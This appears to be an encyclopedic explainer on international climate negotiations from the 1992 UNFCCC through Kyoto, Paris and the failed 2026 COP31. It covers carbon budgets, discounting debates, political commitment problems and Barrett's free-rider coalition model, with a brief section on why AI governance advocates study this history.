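# Climate negotiations as a precedent for late commitment to a distant threat

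## Climate agreements from 1992 to 2026

International climate agreements are the treaties and conference decisions through which governments try to limit global warming. Governments adopted the parent treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), in 1992 and later negotiated the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 under it. Industrialised countries accepted binding emissions limits under Kyoto, whereas nearly every country writes its own pledge under Paris.

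In the 1992 UNFCCC, governments accepted that they should prevent dangerous climate change. They took another 23 years to reach an agreement under which nearly all of them made pledges. Carbon dioxide emissions from coal, oil and gas still set a record in 2025, according to the yearly Global Carbon Budget, cited in Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026). How much the delay matters depends on how carbon dioxide behaves in the air.

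### Why carbon dioxide accumulates

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon that had been underground for millions of years into the air as carbon dioxide (CO2). CO2 is a greenhouse gas, which means it absorbs heat travelling from the Earth's surface to space. Plants, soils and the ocean have removed about half of what people emitted over the last several decades, according to *Carbon Dioxide Residence Time in the Atmosphere* (2023), a note from Duke University, and the rest has stayed in the air. Removal is slow, and half of the CO2 emitted in a given year is typically still in the air 30 years later.

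Natural processes do not remove all of the emitted CO2 from the atmosphere on any timescale that matters to a government. Archer (2009) reviewed the literature and compared several carbon cycle models. In all of them, 20 to 35% of the CO2 remains in the atmosphere after the air and ocean reach equilibrium, which takes 2 to 20 centuries. After that, only rock weathering and other very slow processes remove the rest.

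If a city shuts its dirtiest power stations, its smog clears within days or weeks, because the pollutants fall out of the air almost as fast as the chimneys add them. But the closures do very little to reduce the CO2 already in the air, and only slow the rate at which more is added.

Warming rises with the total CO2 emitted over time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 raises the global surface temperature by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. It puts total CO2 emissions between 1850 and 2019 at 2,390 billion tonnes, give or take 240 billion. Multiplying the two gives about 1.1°C of warming. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* gives a best estimate of 1.07°C for all human-caused warming up to the decade 2010–2019. The two results match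 partly by luck, because the IPCC's estimate also includes warming from methane and other gases and cooling from aerosols (fine particles, many of them from burning fuel, that reflect sunlight), which largely offset each other.

By the same arithmetic, lower emissions slow the warming but do not stop it. Gulf News reports projected emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes of CO2 for 2026, including deforestation, enough to add about 0.02°C. If countries halved their emissions, the following year would still add about 0.01°C. The temperature levels off only at net zero, when people put no more CO2 into the air than they take out, and the IPCC treats net zero as a requirement for stabilising the temperature at any level, whether 1.5°C or 4°C. Even then, the temperature does not fall back. The ocean goes on absorbing CO2, which would cool the surface, but it also absorbs less heat each year as it warms,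 which would warm the surface, and the two effects roughly cancel.

For any temperature limit, the world can emit only a fixed amount of additional CO2, called the carbon budget. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) estimates that human-caused warming had reached 1.37°C by 2025. The remaining budget for 1.5°C in late 2026 was 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate. If governments agree ten years late, the budget they have to divide among themselves is smaller by the amount emitted in those ten years.

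Because CO2 accumulates in the atmosphere, a tonne emitted in 1900 has contributed about as much to today's warming as a tonne emitted in 2010. Countries that industrialised early therefore carry a large share of the responsibility for the warming so far, however fast emissions now grow elsewhere. This argument runs through all the talks. Vasilopoulos reports in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* that the Saudi negotiator was still making it at the 2026 conference, claiming that Arab nations had produced less than 2% of historical emissions.

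### What governments promised in 1992

In June 1988 James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told a US Senate committee that the Earth was warming and that he could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect with high confidence. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC the same year. In December 1990 the UN General Assembly opened treaty negotiations through resolution 45/212. The negotiators first met in February 1991 and adopted a text in New York on 9 May 1992, and governments began to sign it that June at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro (IIED, *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC*).

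The United Nations' *Report of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (1992) contains the full text of the Framework Convention on Climate Change. Article 2 sets the objective of stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would "prevent dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". Countries should do this soon enough for ecosystems to adapt, food production to remain secure and economies to go on developing. The negotiators did not specify what concentration or temperature would be "dangerous", and no climate treaty contained a temperature limit until the Paris Agreement.

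Much of the later trouble came from the principle in Article 3 that countries should act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", with developed countries taking the lead. The preamble, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, gives the reasoning: developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, emissions per person in developing countries were still low, and developing countries' share would grow as they met their needs. So the negotiators knew in 1992 that limits on developed countries alone would cover a shrinking share of emissions.

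Article 4 sets out the parties' duties, which differ by group. Every party must publish an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, run a national programme to limit them, and cooperate on technology, research and adaptation. It sets no quantities for these duties. Under the article, how far developing countries carry out their duties depends on whether rich countries provide money and technology. It also treats economic development and the eradication of poverty as developing countries' "first and overriding priorities".

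Countries in Annex I, which in 1992 listed 35 industrialised countries and the European Community, have greater obligations. Eleven of the 35 were formerly communist countries moving to a market economy. The other 24 and the Community also had to provide "new and additional" money to developing countries.

The drafters split the nearest thing to an emissions target between two subparagraphs, one giving the deadline and the other the baseline. In Article 4.2(a), the Annex I countries recognise that a return to "earlier levels" of emissions by the end of the decade would help to change the long-term trend. Article 4.2(b) requires them to report on their policies and projected emissions "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels". The countries must adopt policies and report on them, but getting back to the 1990 level by 2000 is only an aim. The vagueness came from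 a disagreement over the target. According to United Nations University, the European Community, Japan and most other countries wanted it, the United States opposed it, and it ended up as a voluntary goal.

Governments agreed to this much despite scientific uncertainty. They acknowledged in the preamble that predictions of climate change contained "many uncertainties", particularly about its timing, size and regional pattern. In Article 3 they agreed that, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, countries should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone precautionary measures. But they wrote "should", and they added in the same paragraph that measures should be cost-effective, so a reluctant government has considerable room to delay.

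A country that misses the 1990 aim faces no penalty. Unless the countries in a dispute have agreed in advance to accept a court or an arbitrator, the last compulsory step is a conciliation commission, whose recommendation they need only consider in good faith. Any party can leave on one year's notice once it has been a member for three years. Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg report in *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* that the Trump administration said in January 2026 that the United States would become the first country to leave.

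The firm obligations of 1992 were to count emissions, report them and keep meeting. Article 4.2(d) also required the first conference to review whether the Annex I commitments were adequate and to act on what it found. This requirement led to the much stronger commitments of Kyoto.

### The IPCC and the Conference of the Parties

The IPCC does no original research and recommends no policies. Volunteer scientists review the published literature and write a full assessment every five to eight years, with special reports in between, such as the October 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This tends to make the summaries cautious, but also makes them awkward for a government to disown, since its own delegate has accepted every sentence. The reports use a fixed scale to describe probability. "Likely" means a probability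 of at least 66%, so there is up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside the likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C of warming for each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The Conference of the Parties (COP), the yearly meeting of the countries that belong to the UNFCCC, makes the convention's decisions and is its supreme body under Article 7. COP1 met in Berlin in 1995 and COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. A COP can adopt a new treaty under the convention, which binds only the countries that ratify it. It can also adopt decisions, which settle rules, direct the work of the convention's other bodies and record political commitments. Most press coverage of a COP concerns the cover decision, the text that sums up what governments have agreed to say jointly that year.

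Each party has one vote, but the parties do not vote on matters of substance. The convention left the first COP to adopt its own rules of procedure, which could have included majority voting. The parties have never agreed on that rule, so their decisions need consensus. The president of the conference declares a decision adopted if no party formally objects, so not every party has to say yes. Presidents have some discretion. At Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president of the conference declared a package of decisions adopted while Bolivia was still objecting. A president can hardly do that against a large group. At COP31, the European Union and others rejected the final draft. 1news.az's *COP31 climate talks in Antalya collapse without agreement* quotes the conference's president, Murat Kurum, telling the closing session, "We recognize that there is no consensus on this document".

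Replacing the consensus rule with majority voting would probably have sped up the talks less than one might think. The convention allows amendments by a three-fourths majority as a last resort, but an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so a government that lost the vote could decline to ratify.

### The treaties and how long they took

| Date | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 1988 | Hansen's Senate testimony | A NASA scientist tells US senators that the greenhouse effect is already warming the Earth |
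| February 1991 | Start of talks | Negotiators hold their first session on a climate convention |
| May 1992 | UNFCCC | Governments adopt the parent treaty; in force March 1994 |
| April 1995 | Berlin Mandate (COP1) | Parties find the 1990 aim inadequate and open talks on numerical limits for industrialised countries |
| December 1997 | Kyoto Protocol (COP3) | Industrialised countries accept binding limits; in force February 2005 |
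| December 2009 | Copenhagen (COP15) | Parties fail to adopt the Copenhagen Accord by consensus |
| December 2015 | Paris Agreement (COP21) | Countries agree to write and renew their own pledges; in force November 2016 |
| December 2023 | COP28, Dubai | Parties agree to transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems |
| November 2026 | COP31, Antalya | Parties reach no consensus on a cover decision |

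The Berlin Mandate called for new emission limits for Annex I countries and no new commitments for developing countries, but left the figures to later negotiations. At Kyoto two years later, the industrialised countries accepted individual limits that together would bring their emissions at least 5% below 1990 levels, on average, over the years 2008 to 2012. A fact sheet, *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2025), lists 192 parties to the protocol, but most of them were developing countries whose emissions it did not limit.

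It took two attempts to reach an agreement that included the rest of the world. At Bali in December 2007, the parties gave themselves two years to negotiate a wider agreement. They failed at Copenhagen, where the conference only took note of an accord written by a smaller group of leaders. At Durban in December 2011, they began negotiating again, this time for an agreement that would apply to all parties. The resulting Paris Agreement requires every country to prepare a climate pledge (its nationally determined contribution, or NDC), report on its progress and submit a new pledge every five years, but it does not legally require countries to meet their targets. The shared aim is to keep warming well below 2°C while pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

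Counting from the decision that opened each round of negotiation, the three treaties took this long, in months:

| Treaty | Mandate | Adopted | In force | Mandate to adoption | Adoption to force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC | 21 December 1990 | 9 May 1992 | 21 March 1994 | 17 | 22 | 39 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 7 April 1995 | 11 December 1997 | 16 February 2005 | 32 | 86 | 118 |
| Paris Agreement | 11 December 2011 | 12 December 2015 | 4 November 2016 | 48 | 11 | 59 |

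The conditions for entry into force explain a good part of the differences in how soon the agreements took effect. The UNFCCC needed 50 ratifications, from any countries. The United States ratified in October 1992, five months after adoption, and according to Down To Earth's *Damn the torpedoes! Trump ditches a crucial climate treaty* (2026), its example led hesitant signatories to follow. Kyoto needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's CO2 emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36% of those emissions, refused to ratify, so Russia, with about 17%, could decide whether the protocol took effect. It ratified only in late 2004. Paris also had thresholds for both ratifications and emissions, but used world emissions, and countries met them in under a year.

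Kyoto, the only one of the three treaties to set binding emission limits for named countries, took by far the longest to come into force. But three cases are too few to show that stronger treaties are slower, and Paris, whose pledges are not binding, took longer to negotiate than Kyoto did.

The negotiations that produced the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement took up only 80 of the 283 months between the adoption of the UNFCCC and the adoption of Paris. The other 203 months include the three years before Berlin, the long wait for Kyoto's ratifications and the two years of talks that ended at Copenhagen. Governments met every year throughout and settled many technical rules, but for most of the period no round of talks was under way that would end in a new treaty.

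Since Paris, the COPs have worked mainly through decisions, including the COP28 text on fossil fuels. The dispute at COP31 centred on whether to reaffirm that text, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The parties adopted decisions on several separate agenda items there, and the failure of the cover decision did not cancel any obligations from earlier years.

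### Why people concerned with AI study this history

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. People who want international agreements on it look to the climate talks because governments there also had to decide about a global threat while experts still disagreed about its size and timing. In *After Paris* (2025), Jared Perlo, a policy analyst at the French Center for AI Security, finds it encouraging that countries at Berlin rejected their earlier efforts as inadequate and pressed for binding commitments some years before the scientific consensus was strong, which he dates to 2001. He wants governments to do the same for AI and draft the text of an agreement before severe risks become concrete. He also finds a warning in the climate talks, which took 21 conferences to reach the Paris Agreement. He considers that agreement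 meagre and does not think governments will have that long with AI. He grants that the two cases differ in who takes part, since a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, control the development of advanced AI, while greenhouse gases come from a much wider group.

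## Why costs now and damages later delay agreement

Cutting emissions has immediate costs, such as new power stations, more expensive fuel and lost jobs in coal towns. Because carbon dioxide accumulates, much of the damage avoided would have come decades later, after most of the negotiators had died. How much a government should spend now depends on what a benefit that far off is worth today, and the two best-known estimates of that value differ by a factor of about fifty.

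### Discounting and the Stern–Nordhaus dispute

Economists compare sums in different years by discounting, which is compound interest in reverse. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains that at a rate of 3%, £103 a year from now has a present value of £100. The choice of rate makes little difference over one year but largely determines the present value of sums a century away.

The usual starting point for choosing the rate is a formula that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

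r = δ + η × g

Here r is the discount rate, g is growth in consumption per person, and δ is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which well-being counts for less just because it comes later. The elasticity, η, measures how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. So the formula contains two reasons to discount the future, impatience and the expectation that later generations will be better off.

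In the 2006 review of climate economics that he led for the British government, Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at about 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5%, η at 2 and growth at 2%, which gives 5.5%.

Suppose that this year's emissions will do 1 trillion dollars of damage in 100 years. At Stern's rate, it is worth paying up to about 249 billion dollars today to prevent that damage. At Nordhaus's 5.5%, the limit is only about 4.7 billion. But Nordhaus expected growth to slow, and his rate falls with it. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts his long-term rate at 4.5%, which would raise the limit to about 12 billion dollars, still only a twentieth of the amount at Stern's rate.

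Stern chose δ on ethical grounds, because he thought a person's date of birth was no reason to give their well-being less weight. He kept the 0.1% only for the chance that humanity dies out for some other reason, which at that rate comes to about 10% over a century. Nordhaus based his rate on the returns investors earn. If a government can get 5.5% elsewhere, it can invest 4.7 billion dollars now and leave future generations the full trillion to repair the damage or compensate for it. *Debating Climate Economics* quotes Nordhaus as saying that "the Review's radical revision arises because of an extreme assumption about discounting".

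The obvious problem with the investment argument is that no government has set up such a fund. Descendants who inherit the damage without the trillion gain nothing because someone could have invested it. But Stern's rate has strange consequences too. Nordhaus imagined a flaw in the climate system that would cost the world 0.1% of its consumption every year from 2200 onward. Under Stern's assumptions, people today should give up more than half of a year's world consumption to remove it, though the people they would be helping would probably be far richer.

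The Cambridge economist Dasgupta (2006) took a position between the two. He agreed that nobody should discount the well-being of future generations simply because they come later, but noted that 0.1% was very low compared with the values other climate economists used. His main objection was to Stern's η of 1, which he thought gave too little weight to inequality and so required a poorer present generation to sacrifice a great deal for richer future ones.

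Stern later argued in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2* (2014) that many discussions of discounting went astray, partly because they paid too little attention to how large the damage might be, and partly because they overlooked problems with the information that markets provide. The first point follows from the Ramsey formula. If warming is bad enough to make people poorer by 1% a year, g is negative, and Stern's own values give a discount rate of −0.9%. Damage in that future should then count for more than the same damage today. A modeller who fixes growth at 2% assumes that this will not happen.

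Experts now mostly favour discount rates closer to Stern's than to Nordhaus's. Drupp and colleagues asked over 200 academics who had published on discounting what rate a government should use for public projects with effects more than 100 years away. The median answer was 2% and the mean 2.3%. Martin Weitzman's 2001 survey of over 2,000 economists had produced a median of 3% and a mean of 4%. Answers in the newer survey ranged from 0 to 10%, but 92% of the experts were comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3%, and over three-quarters accepted 2%.

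At a discount rate of 2%, the trillion dollars of damage is worth $138 billion today. At 1% it is worth $370 billion and at 3% only $52 billion, so the range of rates on which Drupp and colleagues found agreement still allows a sevenfold difference. The experts also disagreed about the reasons for their rates. The most common value for pure time preference was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. Most did not follow the simple Ramsey formula when they recommended a rate. Some adjusted for uncertainty about growth, which normally lowers the rate because a cautious planner saves more when the future might turn out poor.

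Early versions of the survey were circulating by 2015, before two changes in American policy. The White House budget office adopted a discount rate of 2% in 2023, and in 2025 the Trump administration returned to the older guidance, with rates of 3% and 7%.

Discounting can explain why a government would start slowly, but not why it would do almost nothing. To meet Stern's goal, the world would have had to cut emissions by about 3% a year, starting almost immediately. Most other economists favoured more gradual cuts. But even Nordhaus, who called for the least action, wanted governments to put a price on carbon straight away, starting low and rising over time. In 2007, few governments outside Europe had a comparable price.

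### The case for waiting and the case against it

A government may also delay because it expects to know more later. Suppose it can spend 100 now to prevent damage that will be either 240 or nothing, with equal odds. If it acts now, it gains 20 on average (half of 240, less the 100). If it waits ten years, learns whether the damage will occur, and spends the money only if it will, it gains 70 on average. Money spent on a power station is hard to recover, so keeping the choice open has a value, which economists call option value.

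Wigley, Richels and Edmonds argued in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations* (1996) that the world could stabilize carbon dioxide at a given concentration at lower cost if it made most of its cuts later. Companies could replace old plants at the end of their working lives, and engineers would have time to develop better alternatives. They warned that this did not justify doing nothing, since the alternatives would not appear without effort.

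Waiting is less attractive if delay itself does harm. Emissions are sunk too, because nobody can cheaply remove them from the air. If ten years of waiting lock in 120 of the possible 240, the government that waits can prevent only the other 120. Its average gain falls from 70 to 10, which is less than it would have gained by acting at the start. The two choices are equally good when the locked-in loss is 100. The argument for waiting therefore depends on how much a government will learn and how much damage it will lock in while it learns.

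Scientists made slow progress on the central question of how much carbon dioxide warms the Earth. A 1979 report to the US National Academy of Sciences, led by Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013. It did not narrow the likely range, to 2.5 to 4°C, until 2021, so a government that had waited for a clearly better estimate would have waited 42 years.

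Solar power became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2023, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Much of the fall came from manufacturers building panels in ever larger numbers, at first for a few subsidised markets such as Germany. If every government had waited for panels to become cheap, prices would have fallen later.

Weitzman also objected to waiting, but because of the small chance of a catastrophe. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that scientists have too little evidence about extreme warming to rule it out with confidence. Higher levels of warming are less likely, but their probability may fall more slowly than the harm rises. The worst cases then dominate the expected loss, which has no upper limit in his formal model. He put the chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause more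 than 10°C of warming at very roughly 5%, counting the effect of slow natural releases of carbon. On this view, cutting emissions is mainly insurance against catastrophe, and it would come too late if countries waited until they knew one was under way.

Nordhaus replied that the unlimited loss follows only from special assumptions about the probabilities and people's aversion to risk. Taken literally, the model would also justify spending nearly everything on any other remote catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike. The evidence has also shifted against Weitzman's numbers. In 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely (at least 90% probable) that doubling carbon dioxide causes between 2 and 5°C of warming, although this range leaves out some of the slow releases that he included. His more modest point, that a policy based only on the most likely outcome will undervalue early action, still holds.

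### Whether people ignore climate change because it feels far away

Many writers on climate communication have explained delay more simply, arguing that people do not act on a threat that seems to affect other people, in other places, later. Psychologists call this remoteness psychological distance. They theorize that people think about distant things in abstract terms, which makes them less inclined to act.

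The early evidence partly supported this idea. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (2012), used a survey of 1,822 people across Britain from early 2010. They asked how near people thought the effects were in time and place, whom they would affect and how certain they were. Those who saw climate change as closer were generally more worried about it. But people who expected serious effects in developing countries were also more willing to save energy, the opposite of what a simple distance theory predicts. A single survey also cannot separate cause from effect, because people who already worry about climate change may come to see it as close.

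Experiments deal better with that problem, and they have supported the theory less. In *Framing and Communicating Climate Change* (2010), Spence and Pidgeon gave about 160 students information about the effects of climate change either in their own region or further away. Students who read about the distant effects judged climate change to be more severe.

*The Psychological Distance of Climate Change Is Overestimated* (2023), a literature review by Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, concluded that most people already see climate change as happening now and near them. In the 2021 World Risk Poll of about 125,000 people in 121 countries, for example, about two-thirds called climate change a threat to their own country over the next 20 years. The review also found no consistent link between how close people felt to the problem and how much they did about it. In some studies people who felt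 closer did more, and in others they did less or there was no difference. Experiments that made climate change feel closer mostly failed to make people more willing to act.

Psychological distance therefore seems a weak explanation for the delay. The studies mostly measure attitudes and intentions, so they provide little evidence of how people vote when a policy raises their fuel bills.

### Leaders who pay today and cannot bind their successors

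Voters seem to reward politicians for benefits they can see. Healy and Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), compared US disaster spending by county with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the governing party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on disaster preparation, though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. A leader who cuts emissions is in a worse position than one who builds flood defences, because the benefits arrive well after the next election and most of them go to people in other countries.

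Even a leader who is willing to accept this has trouble making a promise that lasts. In *Implementing Long-Term Climate Policy* (2009), Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal begin their account of this difficulty with time inconsistency, which means that the best plan today may no longer be the best choice when it is time to carry it out. A government might announce a high carbon tax for ten years' time so that companies invest in clean plants. Once the companies have built them, the government can please voters by dropping the tax. The companies can see this coming, so they invest less, and the policy fails before the government has dropped the tax.

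The second difficulty is that a government may keep its promises and then lose an election. Australia introduced a carbon price in July 2012, and a new government repealed it two years later. The third is that no authority above governments can hold them to an international commitment. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal stress that a long-term policy has to survive all three difficulties.

Governments can make their climate commitments harder to reverse. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 put long-term targets into law and set up an independent committee to advise on them and report on progress. This makes backing out more politically damaging, but Parliament can still repeal the Act, and in October 2025 the leader of the Conservative opposition promised to do so. Other governments have to allow for such reversals when deciding how much to offer in return for a promise.

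### Why a lasting deal is worth haggling over

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that caring about the distant future makes an agreement easier for countries to keep but harder to reach. A country that cheats gains once and may lose the other side's cooperation for many years, so it has more reason to comply. But each side will also live with the terms for longer, which gives both more reason to hold out for better ones.

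Suppose two countries can choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. A country gets 3 a year from the deal it prefers, 2 a year from the other, and nothing without a deal. If it holds out for the deal it prefers, it loses 2 for every year of deadlock but gains an extra 1 a year for the life of the deal if its rival gives in first. Leaving discounting aside, that extra gain offsets five years of deadlock if the deal lasts 10 years, and 25 years of deadlock if it lasts 50. Neither country knows how long the other can hold out, and each has a reason to look more patient than it is. They find out by waiting, so both can lose years of benefits even though either deal would have been better than none.

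Climate negotiators had good reason to think that early terms would last. The list of industrialised countries in the 1992 convention determined who had to accept limits under Kyoto, and countries were still arguing over that division decades later. Deadlock also hurt governments less than it hurts the two sides in Fearon's model, who start losing benefits immediately. A government that held out for better terms in the 1990s saved its voters money, while most of the damage would fall on people who were too young to vote or not yet born.

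The climate treaties fit only loosely with the argument that countries take longer to agree on terms that will bind them for longer. The Kyoto Protocol's first limits covered just five years, and negotiators needed 32 months to agree on them. The Paris Agreement has no end date and took 48 months. But Paris also placed obligations on nearly every country, which could by itself explain the extra time.

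Fearon's argument also depends on countries expecting the deal to hold. If a country thinks it can later ignore the terms or leave, it has less reason to bargain hard over them. Canada announced its withdrawal from Kyoto in December 2011, when its emissions were far above its limit, and faced no penalty.

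## Free-riding between countries

After Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, it still benefited from the cuts that the remaining members made. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne cut in Germany slows warming in Canada as much as a tonne cut in Alberta. Economists say a country free-rides when it benefits from other countries' efforts while making less effort itself. The temptation is strong because most of the harm from a country's emissions falls on other countries. On average, a country bears less than 10% of it, according to *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015).

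No authority can force governments to contribute, so a climate treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The economist Scott Barrett modeled such treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In the simplest form of his model, no more than three countries stay in.

### Why the coalition stops at three

Suppose there are N identical countries. Each chooses an amount of pollution to cut, q, which economists call its abatement. Cutting q units costs the country cq²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. Each unit cut by any country gives every country a benefit of b.

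A country that has already cut its emissions by q units faces a cost of about cq for the next unit. Acting alone, it ignores the benefit to other countries and stops when that cost reaches its own benefit per unit, b, so it cuts b/c units. If k countries form a coalition and do what is best for them jointly, each counts the benefit to all k members and cuts kb/c units. If all N countries joined, each would cut N times as much as it would alone.

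A member that leaves goes back to b/c and saves most of its costs. The other k − 1 members now have one country fewer to consider, so they reduce their own abatement to (k − 1)b/c each. Subtracting costs from benefits gives the country's payoff in each case:

Staying: (b²/c) × (k²/2 − k + N)

Leaving: (b²/c) × ((k − 1)² − k + N + 1/2)

A member does at least as well by staying as by leaving when k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, or equivalently (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, which holds only for k from 1 to 3. With three members, each does equally well either way. If a fourth country joined, it would do better to leave again.

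With ten countries and b = c = 1, the results are:

| Size of coalition | Total abatement | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

All ten countries would be much better off with full cooperation than with no agreement. But a country that leaves full cooperation raises its own payoff from 50 to 81.5. Each country does better by abating only 1 unit whatever the others do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The coalition of three achieves only 6 of the 90 extra units of abatement that full cooperation would bring.

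The limit of three does not depend on b. If the harm from pollution doubles, so that b = 2, total abatement rises to 20 without an agreement, 32 with the coalition of three and 200 with full cooperation. But the gain from leaving the coalition grows in the same proportion as the gain from staying. In this model, then, if countries learned that climate change was worse than expected, they would cut emissions more, but a fourth country would still not stay in the coalition.

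The number three comes from the model's assumptions that countries are identical, that costs rise with the square of abatement, and that each unit cut is worth as much as the last. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) notes that larger coalitions can hold under other assumptions about costs and benefits, but only when full cooperation would differ little from what countries would do anyway. Nordhaus reviewed this literature and found almost universal agreement that climate coalitions without outside penalties either have few members or make only modest emissions cuts.

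The members could threaten to abandon the treaty if anyone left. If the threat were believed, nobody would leave, because the leaver would get 9.5 instead of 81.5. But carrying it out would reduce the payoff of each of the other nine from 41.5 to 9.5, so a country thinking of leaving has little reason to believe them. Barrett's 1994 paper also includes a version in which countries interact repeatedly and can punish one another, but only with punishments they would not want to renegotiate afterwards. Even then, a treaty achieves little when many countries are involved.

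Paying reluctant countries to join can lead to endless bargaining over how to divide the gains. In Nordhaus's example, three countries gain 300 from an agreement and split it equally, but any two of them can decide the terms. Two could propose 110 each for themselves and 80 for the third. The third could then offer one of them a better deal, and the bargaining could continue indefinitely. He saw the same weakness in Kyoto's separate national targets, because a looser limit for one country meant a tighter limit for another.

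Countries differ greatly in size, and a large one keeps more of the benefit of its own emissions cuts. Nordhaus modelled this by having each country, acting alone, set a carbon price (a charge on each tonne of CO2) equal to its share of world output times the worldwide damage from a tonne. The average price across the world is then about 12% of the price that would be best for all countries together.

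### What happened under Kyoto

Kyoto's emissions limits for 2008–2012 ranged from 8% below the 1990 level for the European Union to 10% above it for Iceland. The United States accepted a 7% cut, and Japan and Canada accepted 6% each. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, though the collapse of the Soviet economy had already reduced its emissions by about a third.

The penalty for missing a limit was weak. Under rules that governments agreed in 2001, a country that emitted 10 million tonnes too much would lose 13 million tonnes from its allowance in the next period. But nobody had yet set the limits for that period, so the country could ask for a looser one when it helped to negotiate its own limit. It could also leave the treaty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, judged the limits too generous and argued that tightening them would not help unless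 a new treaty also enforced both participation and compliance.

The United States was already unlikely to ratify the Kyoto Protocol before the conference began. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. It opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited industrialised countries' emissions without also requiring new limits on developing countries in the same period. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it. President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001, objecting that it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would harm the economy.

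Canada had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but by 2010 its emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level. The government estimated that complying would cost 14 billion Canadian dollars, largely for permits from other countries. The protocol allowed members to leave on a year's notice, and Canada's withdrawal took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the period covered by its emissions limit ended.

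IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014) reports a lecture that year in which Nordhaus claimed that countries had dropped out of Kyoto one by one once cuts became expensive, and that there were "no penalties for dropping out". He was right about the penalties, but only Canada formally withdrew. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the protocol but refused new limits for 2013 to 2020.

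More than 30 countries kept their limits for the first period, far more than the three in Barrett's simplest model. One explanation is that Kyoto required so little of its members that they had no strong reason to leave. This fits Russia and much of eastern Europe, but western Europe less well. Climate Home News' *Why it's wrong to label the Kyoto Protocol a disaster* cites a 1999 comparison of 11 models, which projected that without new policies, western European emissions would be 12 to 55% above the 1990 level by 2010. Emissions from the 15 countries then in the European Union ended up about 10% below that level. The recession that began in 2008 explains some of the difference, and the forecasts may also have been too high.

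### How much Kyoto reduced emissions

To measure what Kyoto did, researchers have to estimate what the same countries would have emitted without it. Comparing members with non-members is misleading, because a government that expects its emissions to fall anyway has less to lose by accepting a limit. *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) tried to avoid this problem by using membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept Kyoto limits. Countries that join the court tend to be more willing to accept international rules, and joining should have no direct effect on emissions.

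Aichele and Felbermayr found that Kyoto's limits reduced emissions within the committed countries by about 7%. But the limits did not reduce those countries' carbon footprints, which count the emissions from making everything a country consumes, including its imports. Imported emissions rose by about 14 percentage points relative to domestic ones. They concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions. Economists call a shift of emissions to countries without limits carbon leakage. Leakage adds a reason to free-ride that Barrett's simple model leaves out, since a country outside the treaty can gain factories as well as a cooler climate.

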